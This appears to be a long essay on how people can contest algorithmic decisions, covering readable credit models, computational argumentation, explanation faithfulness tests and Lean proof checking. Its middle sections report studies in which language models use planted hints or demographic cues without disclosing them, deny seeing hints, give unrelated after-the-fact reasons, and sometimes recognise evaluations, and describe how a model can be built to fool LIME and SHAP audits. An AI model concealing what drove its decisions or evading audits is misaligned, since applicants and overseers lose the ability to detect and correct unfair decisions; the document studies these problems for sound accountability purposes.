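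Later evidence mostly supports this. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets, so its results do not show how much accuracy, if any, a lender would give up by choosing a readable model over an opaque one. But it found no method that was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, and no good way to predict the best method from the data. A lender that has tried one readable model and found it inadequate has therefore not shown that it needs an opaque one. Methods that search for very short models took considerably longer to train.

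The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one immediately. They are accurate but opaque. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last stage so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes, and the resulting models performed on par with existing ones on 55 datasets. A lender could then show an applicant which past borrowers it had compared her with, and she could argue that they were too different from her. She still could not see why they counted as similar, because the earlier stages remain opaque.

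Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform. This rule seems easy to defend, because it would take a lender some staff time and computing but give courts and regulators a figure they could use to test the claim that secrecy or complexity is necessary.

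#### What people do with a readable model

Critics doubt that readable models help people as much as Rudin expects. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people, some of whom could see inside a model while others saw only its predictions. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. Seeing inside a model also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were using predictions rather than disputing decisions about themselves, so an applicant with a strong motive to find the error might do better. Still, a lender should not assume that employees will catch mistakes just because they can see the formula.

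*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) criticises models that add up separate contributions, as the credit score does, because different versions can fit the data equally well but suggest different interpretations. For example, the lender could rewrite its formula to start at 10 instead of 20, add 10 points for a clean record, and subtract 10 for each missed payment after the first. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but the first missed payment would now appear as a lost bonus rather than a penalty.

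Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in disputes between opponents. The credit example suggests that publishing the formula would help a great deal. The lender could still choose a flattering baseline, but the applicant could redo the calculation with a different one.

### Arguments with premises people can attack

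An applicant would learn from a published formula that each year at her address is worth three points, but not why. The lender presumably believes that people who stay put repay their debts. If it said so, she could reply that she moved because her landlord sold the building, which has no bearing on her reliability.

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents reasons in this form. It treats each reason as a separate argument, records which arguments attack or support which others, and calculates which conclusions survive. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, illustrate its use with a lender that follows three rules:

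- An employed applicant with no career breaks has continuous employment.
- An applicant with continuous employment gets a loan.
- An applicant without continuous employment does not.

A parent who was refused a loan after taking leave could object to the refusal itself or to the reasoning in her case, which treats parental leave as a gap in employment. A regulator could dispute whether continuous employment should decide loans at all. A feature attribution would show the parent only that career breaks had counted against her. A justification written as rules shows her the step that went wrong, and the lender can correct it by adding an exception for parental leave.

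Many of these systems also give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose a lender starts the claim "this applicant will default" at 0.5 and refuses the loan if the claim ends above 0.6. The argument that the applicant missed a payment supports the claim and has strength 0.6. Under one common rule, it moves the claim 60% of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.8 and a refusal. The applicant then objects that the missed payment was somebody else's, and the lender gives her objection a strength of 0.9. This cuts the strength of the missed-payment argument by 90%, to 0.06. The claim falls to 0.53, and she gets the loan.

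*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) develops explanations based on changing such strengths. The applicant could learn that she needs to reduce the strength of the missed-payment argument to 0.2 or below, which is more useful for a challenge than being told to earn more. The approach's weakness is that somebody has to choose the strengths. If the lender rated her objection at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the claim would end at 0.65 and the refusal would stand. She would need to be able to take a dispute over that rating to someone other than the lender.

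Writing out all the arguments by hand would be slow, so researchers have turned to language models. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes using a language model to suggest the arguments and the links between them, and a separate program with fixed rules to work out which arguments are acceptable. The language model then cannot determine the conclusion directly, though it could still influence the result by leaving an argument out. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) aims to let people correct the general set of arguments as well as the reasoning in a single case. It includes an experiment on recommending treatments for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. If a lender corrected its general set of arguments after one parent's successful objection, the correction would also protect the next parent.

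Argumentation could also help the official who makes the decision. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, advocate it as a basis for systems that set out competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. In the earlier housing case, such a system would have shown the official two possible explanations for the monthly deposits, wages or a loan, and listed the sister's note under the loan.

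Much of this is still a plan. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that complete systems would need considerable engineering, and Yin and colleagues offer a research agenda. In any such system, the arguments must determine the decision, so that defeating one can change the result. If an opaque model decides and another program writes the arguments afterwards, the applicant is back in the position that Bordt and colleagues describe, except that the explanation they have to argue against is more elaborate.

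### Citations, test reports and proofs

Language models can also write ordinary prose that cites its sources. Usually, software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model, which cites them in its answer. Some systems write the answer first and then search for support, which is riskier because the search tends to return documents that agree with the answer. A reader can check whether a cited source exists, supports the sentence and is reliable, but omitted sources are harder to notice. The housing refusal could have cited the claimant's bank statements accurately and still omitted her sister's note and the risk score that had determined the outcome of her claim.

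For a validation report, the lender could apply its formula to 10,000 past borrowers and count how many good ones it would have refused. As Huang and Grote explain, such results reliably predict future performance only if the test is large enough and future cases resemble the test cases. A challenger can therefore argue that the test included too few people like her, or that it measured the wrong thing, as when a health system uses the cost of past treatment to measure how ill someone is. Huang and Grote also point out that the developer has to show the system is reliable, whereas a person contesting a single decision has to find the error herself. A good report may even make her task harder, because it gives a reviewer reason to trust the system without showing whether it got her case wrong.

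A formal proof leaves the least to dispute. Once a computer has checked every step, a critic can dispute only the definitions, the assumptions or the relevance of the theorem. Proofs can cover software as well as mathematics. For example, one could prove that a higher income never lowers the credit score if everything else stays the same, which is true here because the weight of 0.8 is positive. The proof would guarantee that no applicant is refused for earning more. But it could not show that 0.8 is a fair weight, or that the missed payment is hers.

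### Matching the form to the audience

For a score as simple as this one, the lender should disclose the formula and the applicant's data, so that anyone can calculate every counterfactual and attribution. If the model is too complex for that, the applicant needs her data, a chance to test her own counterfactuals and an independent examiner who can run the model. The lender should also state the reason for any factor she might dispute. The table shows what each audience could do with each form.

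| Form | Experts | Courts | Affected people and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Run the model to confirm that the change alters the result | Order a review, but rarely overturn a decision on this alone | Plan a new application, and sometimes spot an error |
| Feature attribution | Recalculate it with other methods and baselines | Ask why the lender chose that baseline | Object to a factor that should not count |
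| Readable model | Test the weights and look for better ones | Compare each factor with the law | Recalculate a score and campaign against a rule |
| Structured argument | Attack a premise or the strength given to it | See which objections the decision-maker failed to answer | Add a missing fact or exception |
| Text with citations | Look for misused or missing sources | Compare each claim with the record | Open a source and point out what it really says |
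| Validation report | Dispute the test cases and what the testers measured | Decide whether the tests cover this use | Oppose use of the system, but seldom a single decision |
| Formal proof | Dispute the definitions, the assumptions or the relevance of the theorem | Ask experts what the theorem establishes | Ask what the theorem leaves out, usually with an expert's help |

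## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the result

A justification in any of these forms can still misdescribe the decision it supports. In the earlier housing case, the refusal letter cited the claimant's monthly deposits, but the agency had already refused her because of her risk score. A reviewer could show this without looking inside the software. If the reviewer deleted the deposits from the file and ran the claim again, the system would still refuse it. If the reviewer deleted the changes of address instead, the score would drop, probably below the threshold, and the system would approve the claim. Researchers use tests like this to measure how faithful stated reasons are.

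### Why a plausible reason can be false

When a language model explains its decision, it generates more text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) expresses this with two formulas. The decision is Y = f(X, U₁), where X is the prompt and U₁ stands for unseen influences, such as tendencies learned in training and random variation. The explanation is Z = g(X, Y, U₂), where U₂ stands for further unseen influences. The second formula does not require the explanation to reflect what produced the decision. A model could refuse an applicant because of her surname, then state a reason lenders usually give for refusing someone with her income.

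A reasoning trace can influence the answer because it comes first, but it can also be incomplete. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), models' accounts of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The paper adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, so a model may explain a different decision from the one it would have made without the request.

Feature attributions can also mislead when they describe an approximation of the model. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of an applicant, records the model's results for them and fits a simple weighted sum to those results. The weights are then presented as the explanation, so they describe the model only as well as the sum fits it.

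### The intervention test

The basic test has four steps.

1. Run a case and save the result and the stated reasons.
2. Change one factor, such as the applicant's first name from a man's to a woman's, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the case again and see whether the result changes.
4. If it does, check whether either explanation gives that factor as a reason.

Suppose an auditor changes the applicant's sex in 4,000 loan applications and the result flips in 200 of them. The explanations mention sex in 60 of those 200, so the disclosure rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The rate excludes the other 3,800 applications because they provide no evidence that sex affected the result.

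Language models generate text partly at random, so some results would flip even if the auditor changed nothing. To estimate how many, she should also run each unchanged application twice. If 20 of those results flip, about 20 of the original 200 flips were probably noise, and the disclosure rate among the other 180 could be as high as 33%. Random flips should also split about evenly between the two names, so chance would be very unlikely to produce 130 flips favouring the man's name and only 70 favouring the woman's. With that split, the model would approve 60 more men than women with identical finances, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

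The housing reviewer first ran the test in reverse, removing a reason the letter gave. But suppose a claimant earns too much and owns a second home, and either fact disqualifies her. Removing her income would not change the refusal, even though her income was a genuine ground for it. An unchanged result is therefore cause for suspicion, but the reviewer needs more evidence, such as the agency's logs, to prove that the stated reason was false.

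A model's own counterfactual is easier to test because it is a prediction about how the model would answer if the input changed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the edit a model proposes changes its answer, and how small the edit is. A loan applicant who learns that an income of €55,000 would have been enough could ask the lender to rerun the application with that income.

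### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues started this line of research in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted biasing features in prompts, such as example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted the models' answers but went unmentioned in their reasoning.

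In 2025, Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. According to Young, the study added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and careful trace is not evidence of faithfulness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using it.

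Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The low figures from 2025 are not typical of all models, but even the best model failed to disclose about one influence in ten.

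These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young's most important finding for someone contesting a decision may be the difference between the trace and the answer. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, covers 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Reading only the answers missed more than half of the hint's influence, and in 11.8% of cases neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it. A refused applicant usually receives a letter and never sees the trace, so she gets the less faithful of the two documents.

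#### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a trace false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible when the hint is right. A student who hears that the answer is B may find a sound argument for B and write it down. That argument supports her answer, even if she would never have looked for it without the hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

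The objection is weaker when the question is whether a decision-maker used something it should have ignored. An applicant who suspects that her religion counted against her needs to know whether it changed the result, even if the lender's model then generated a defensible argument for refusing her.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons without any planted hint. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a trace. The same model left out three-quarters of the hints it used, so a model that does well on one test of faithfulness may do badly on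 another.

Anthropic describes the verbalised reasoning of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This could well be true, but it may not help a challenger much, because a trace can accurately predict what a model will do next while omitting what caused that behaviour.

### Asking the model afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether asking a model for its reason reveals what produced its answer. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they planted an instruction to leave him out at the start of the model's reasoning trace. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the "plausible" version said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They then asked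 the model why it had not mentioned him.

| Model | Kept the expected item: extreme | Kept it: plausible | Disclosed the planted reason: extreme | Disclosed it: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the planted text, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the trace influenced the answer. But the models mostly gave unrelated reasons for their answers afterwards, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

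Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of lists made with planted text, so they seem to have asked about Einstein even when the model had included him. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the expected item in only 56.4% of the cases with plausible reasons. If all its disclosures came from those cases, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of them. The same correction barely changes the results for extreme reasons, where DeepSeek-R1's rate would rise to about 7%.

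The planted text is also artificial, since no lender would insert text into a model's trace. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's explanation for refusing an applicant as evidence. The explanation is least likely to include a reason when that reason is disgraceful, which is when the applicant most needs to know it.

### Influences that arrive in documents

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message. A model that handles benefit claims would more often find the influential detail in a file it had retrieved. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied both situations with 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models about contested subjects, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and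 supplied clues to the user's politics or other preferences. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. Some summarized the preference directly, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

Gema and colleagues checked whether each trace stated an intention to fit the answer to the user's preference. A passing mention of the clue did not count. For every model, traces stated this intention less often when the clue came through a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

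The study is weaker evidence that the models' explanations left out a clue's influence. Each scenario appeared with clues pointing in both directions, so an answer that ignored its clue could still match it by chance. Answers matched their clues only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any clue, but some apparently undisclosed influences may still have been coincidences.

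### Loans, jobs and university places

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the intervention test to decisions that people might contest. They gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Another language model read a small sample of these and suggested factors that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers looked at the cases where the two versions received different decisions. They counted the factor as an undisclosed influence if these decisions favoured one version by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of these cases.

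One test of loan decisions varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion changed the decision. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

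Several models also favoured women or applicants from ethnic minorities without saying so, and both of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models, but sometimes only to call them irrelevant. The scoring counted these denials as disclosure too.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain factors secretly in 40 cases and openly in another 40. The method caught 34 of the secret biases and correctly flagged none of the open ones. Its two main weaknesses are that it can find only factors somebody thinks to test, and that a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for such reasons, but it may have missed some flawed ones.

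An undisclosed influence may be lawful and even fair. A lender might have a defensible reason to consider how someone fills in a form, but it would have to state and defend that reason.

### Attributions that look innocent

A model's developer can deliberately make an attribution method give a misleading explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how. Both methods test a model on invented people, who are often unrealistic. LIME alters each number separately, so it might pair an income of €20,000 with a rent of €60,000. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such cases, then built a program that applied a discriminatory rule to people who looked real and a harmless rule to people who looked invented.

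In the test on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, the discriminatory rule used only race, but LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature as most important for every defendant in the test set. The trick also worked in every case on data about crime in different communities, and for 91% of people in a German credit dataset, where the hidden factor was gender. It was less effective against SHAP, moving the top ranking away from the hidden factor in 84% of the Florida cases, 85% of the German cases and all of the community cases. With two irrelevant features instead of one, it succeeded in only 67% of the Florida cases.

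The programs built to fool SHAP sometimes mistook real people for invented ones, so they agreed with the original discriminatory rule in only 91% of the Florida cases and 75% of the community ones. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest lender could fool SHAP this way, but they did not show that any lender has. Researchers are still proposing defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

An intervention test would have a better chance of exposing such a program. If an auditor takes a genuine file and changes only the applicant's race, the result looks much more like a real applicant than the artificial cases LIME generates. But the test could still fail if the lender could recognise her cases some other way, for example because they all came from the regulator's account.

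### Attributions that disagree

Even honest lenders can get different explanations of the same result, because attributions depend on the chosen baseline and often vary between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between methods in their work. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

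Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the most important factors that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts a factor only if both explanations put it in the same position. Suppose one method lists income, missed payments and age, and another lists missed payments, income and address. They share two of three factors, so feature agreement is 67%. Rank agreement is zero because no factor has the same position in both lists.

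For a neural network trained on the Florida data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 10%. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features.

When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen users and researchers, 86% of the responses about how to resolve the conflicts were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions of having no solution. A challenger who obtains a second attribution that contradicts the lender's has therefore shown that another account is available, but not which one is right. To find out, she needs to change the disputed factor and see what the model does.

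### The comparison with human reasons

If Jonathan Haidt is right that people mostly come up with their reasons after they have decided, many loan officers would do badly on these tests too. It may seem unfair to hold software to a higher standard, and simpler to ask whether the reasons it gives are good.

To judge a mathematical proof, we only need to check whether its stated reasons establish the result. Conmy and colleagues found models using illogical shortcuts that made speculative answers to hard problems look rigorous, but a proof checker would reject those shortcuts however persuasive they sounded. Official decisions can be judged in almost the same way when the law allows only one result.

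Judging reasons on their merits fails when more than one result is defensible. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example, a lender could reasonably refuse the loan because of the debt ratio or approve it despite the ratio. Someone who read only the refusal would find nothing wrong with it, and could detect the influence of religion only by comparing it with the other decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of religion.

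*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found racial and gender differences of up to 12% in the rates at which models selected job candidates for interview. The models could infer race and gender from details such as college affiliations, and their reasoning did not reveal the bias. A rejected candidate could read a sensible explanation about her experience and not know that she had grounds to complain.

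Software is also much easier to test than people, which the comparison between them overlooks. Nobody can make a loan officer forget an application and decide it again under a different name, and researchers who study discrimination by employers have to send out matched CVs and compare the replies. A lender can run the same application through a model a thousand times under different names, so it has little excuse for not knowing whether the name changes the result. Courts already sometimes reject contrived reasons from officials, and this test would give them better evidence that a reason was contrived than they usually have.

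### What an outsider needs to run the test

An outsider needs to query the system repeatedly, because one changed result may be due to chance. Suppose an applicant's file is refused in 18 of 20 runs, and the same file with a different name is refused in 9 of 20. If the name had no effect, a gap that large would arise less than once in a hundred such tests. One run of each file could easily miss a real difference or suggest a false one. Finding a small effect across all applicants takes far more queries. Arcuschin and colleagues needed 2,500 pairs of applications to measure the 3.7-point effect of religion.

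The lender must also keep the version of the model that made the decision, and its settings. If the test is run on a replacement model, a different result may come from the new model instead of the changed factor. A lender that rents a model from another company should therefore have a contract that guarantees continued access to the old version.

The lender has to save everything the model received, including the instructions and retrieved documents as well as the application form. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that moving a detail from a document into the user's message can change what the trace discloses, so a summary of the file is a poor substitute. The lender should also save the trace, because outsiders often cannot get it any other way. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study for that reason.

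The test cases should look like ordinary work. Gema and colleagues found signs that models recognised an evaluation in some responses, and excluded those responses from their main results. The highest rate was 14.1%, for one model in one condition. An auditor could take real applications, change one detail in each and mix them with the lender's normal traffic, provided that nobody acts on the results.

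Few refused applicants could do all this themselves. A regulator could run the large test once for each version of a model and publish the results. If lenders let applicants test changes to their own files, as Huang and Grote propose, an applicant could also test hers without the detail she suspects led to the refusal.

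## Submitting the justification to expert review

Scientists reviewing a colleague's paper mostly want to know whether its answer is right, whereas an auditor testing faithfulness wants to know what produced the answer. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods suit the question, the conclusions follow from the results, and the work is new and important enough to publish. They usually take the data on trust. A reviewer may notice that a drug trial had too few patients, but is very unlikely to discover that the laboratory mislabelled its samples. Such mistakes usually emerge, if at all, when another team repeats the study and gets a different result.

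### How many errors reviewers find

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested reviewers by adding eight errors to a paper and counting how many each reviewer reported. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports noticed two on average, and nobody found more than five, as *The Peer Review Process* recounts. Hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports did not help them find more errors.

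*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) reports a larger trial, which Schroter and colleagues ran with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors in each. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found on average only 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Training, which some of the reviewers had received, made little difference.

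Journals normally use several reviewers, who together catch more errors than one would. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of noticing any given major error, independently of the others. The chance that three reviewers all miss it is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so on average they would miss two or three of the major errors in a paper with nine. The real number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. But a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and stop looking for more, so these experiments may understate how often reviewers block a bad paper.

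Published papers contain many errors that reviewers could have caught. In psychology journals, 18% of statistical results were incorrectly reported, according to *The present and future of peer review*. Reviewers also disagree. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* cites studies in which one set of reviewers accepted work that another set might have rejected. Peer review therefore provides some evidence for a claim, but much less than many outsiders assume.

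### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, which is the part of the job that reviewers do worst. Suppose an AI system has to prove in Lean that every multiple of 4 is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself, so for 4k the system has to name that number and prove that the sum is right. It can name 2k and prove that 4k = 2k + 2k, and the kernel, Lean's small trusted checking program, will confirm each step against fixed rules. The kernel will reject any attempt that names 3k instead, because no valid proof exists.

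The software that searches for proofs can therefore be enormous and unreliable without endangering the result, as long as the kernel works. The kernel failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. A week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

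Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the episode to question the value of extra checkers, and could not think of a case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. But nanoda's bug had already been fixed by the time the kernel bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the proof. The lesson is to use several checkers and keep them up to date.

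Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs, so the developers wrote a second version of the checker, con-ron, in another programming language. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) considers it very unlikely that the same compiler bug would affect both. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

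### Checking what the theorem says

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A straightforward way to write this in Lean makes a, b and c "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

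Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon find the mistake. A wrong statement is more dangerous when it is easier to prove than the right one, or when its falsity looks like a discovery. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* omits one extension of the hypothesis for a similar reason. Lean's library defines the relevant function as an infinite sum and gives the sum the value 0 wherever it doesn't converge. The extended hypothesis is about where the function equals zero, so the obvious formal version would count many false zeros. An AI system could correctly refute that version and appear to have disproved a major conjecture.

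The Riemann hypothesis did not have this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib long before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a convenient version. The statements of other theorems are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

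The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. For these it recommends a tool called comparator, which checks that the theorem proved matches one in a trusted file that somebody still has to read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible and think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One danger is that a wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that people later build on it.

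### A proof that nobody can explain yet

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the raw proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and published the scripts so that others could repeat them. He searched all the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption, then ran the proof checker nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the results depend. It found no errors. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also explains why the formal theorems mean what mathematicians think they mean.

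On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it. A shorter proof is easier to contest because more people have a computer that can check it. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

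The checks make the Riemann hypothesis about as certain as any theorem in mathematics, but they do not explain why it is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof are more than 250,000 pages long. Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proved.

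On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026) posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same result, written without AI, in *Hurried Announcement*. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish the writing. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the 940-page draft within hours. Those readers could point to particular passages and ask Masullo to repair them, and they may learn something even if the proof fails. The Lean proof gives them nothing to repair, but so far they can't learn much from it either.

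How much this matters depends on what people want from the theorem. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can use it now, but one who wants to know whether the method would settle other problems has to understand the method. Alpöge's note offers only a starting point, by describing the method as a descendant of an argument Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem.

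### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. A sign error (for example, a plus instead of a minus) had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

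About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. This is expected, since Lean's kernel rejects proofs that depend on a wrong sign. The roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code had only human readers or other AI systems to catch such mistakes.

Even the presence of code can mislead readers. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. In November, Buzzard still knew of no systematic attempt to run the necessary tests on the whole collection, though he had no reason to expect failures.

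Formal proofs used to take too much work to matter much in expert review. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recounts that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work, whereas Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Journals could now reasonably ask anyone submitting an AI-written proof to include a complete formal version. Reviewers would then check the statement of the theorem and judge whether the result is interesting.

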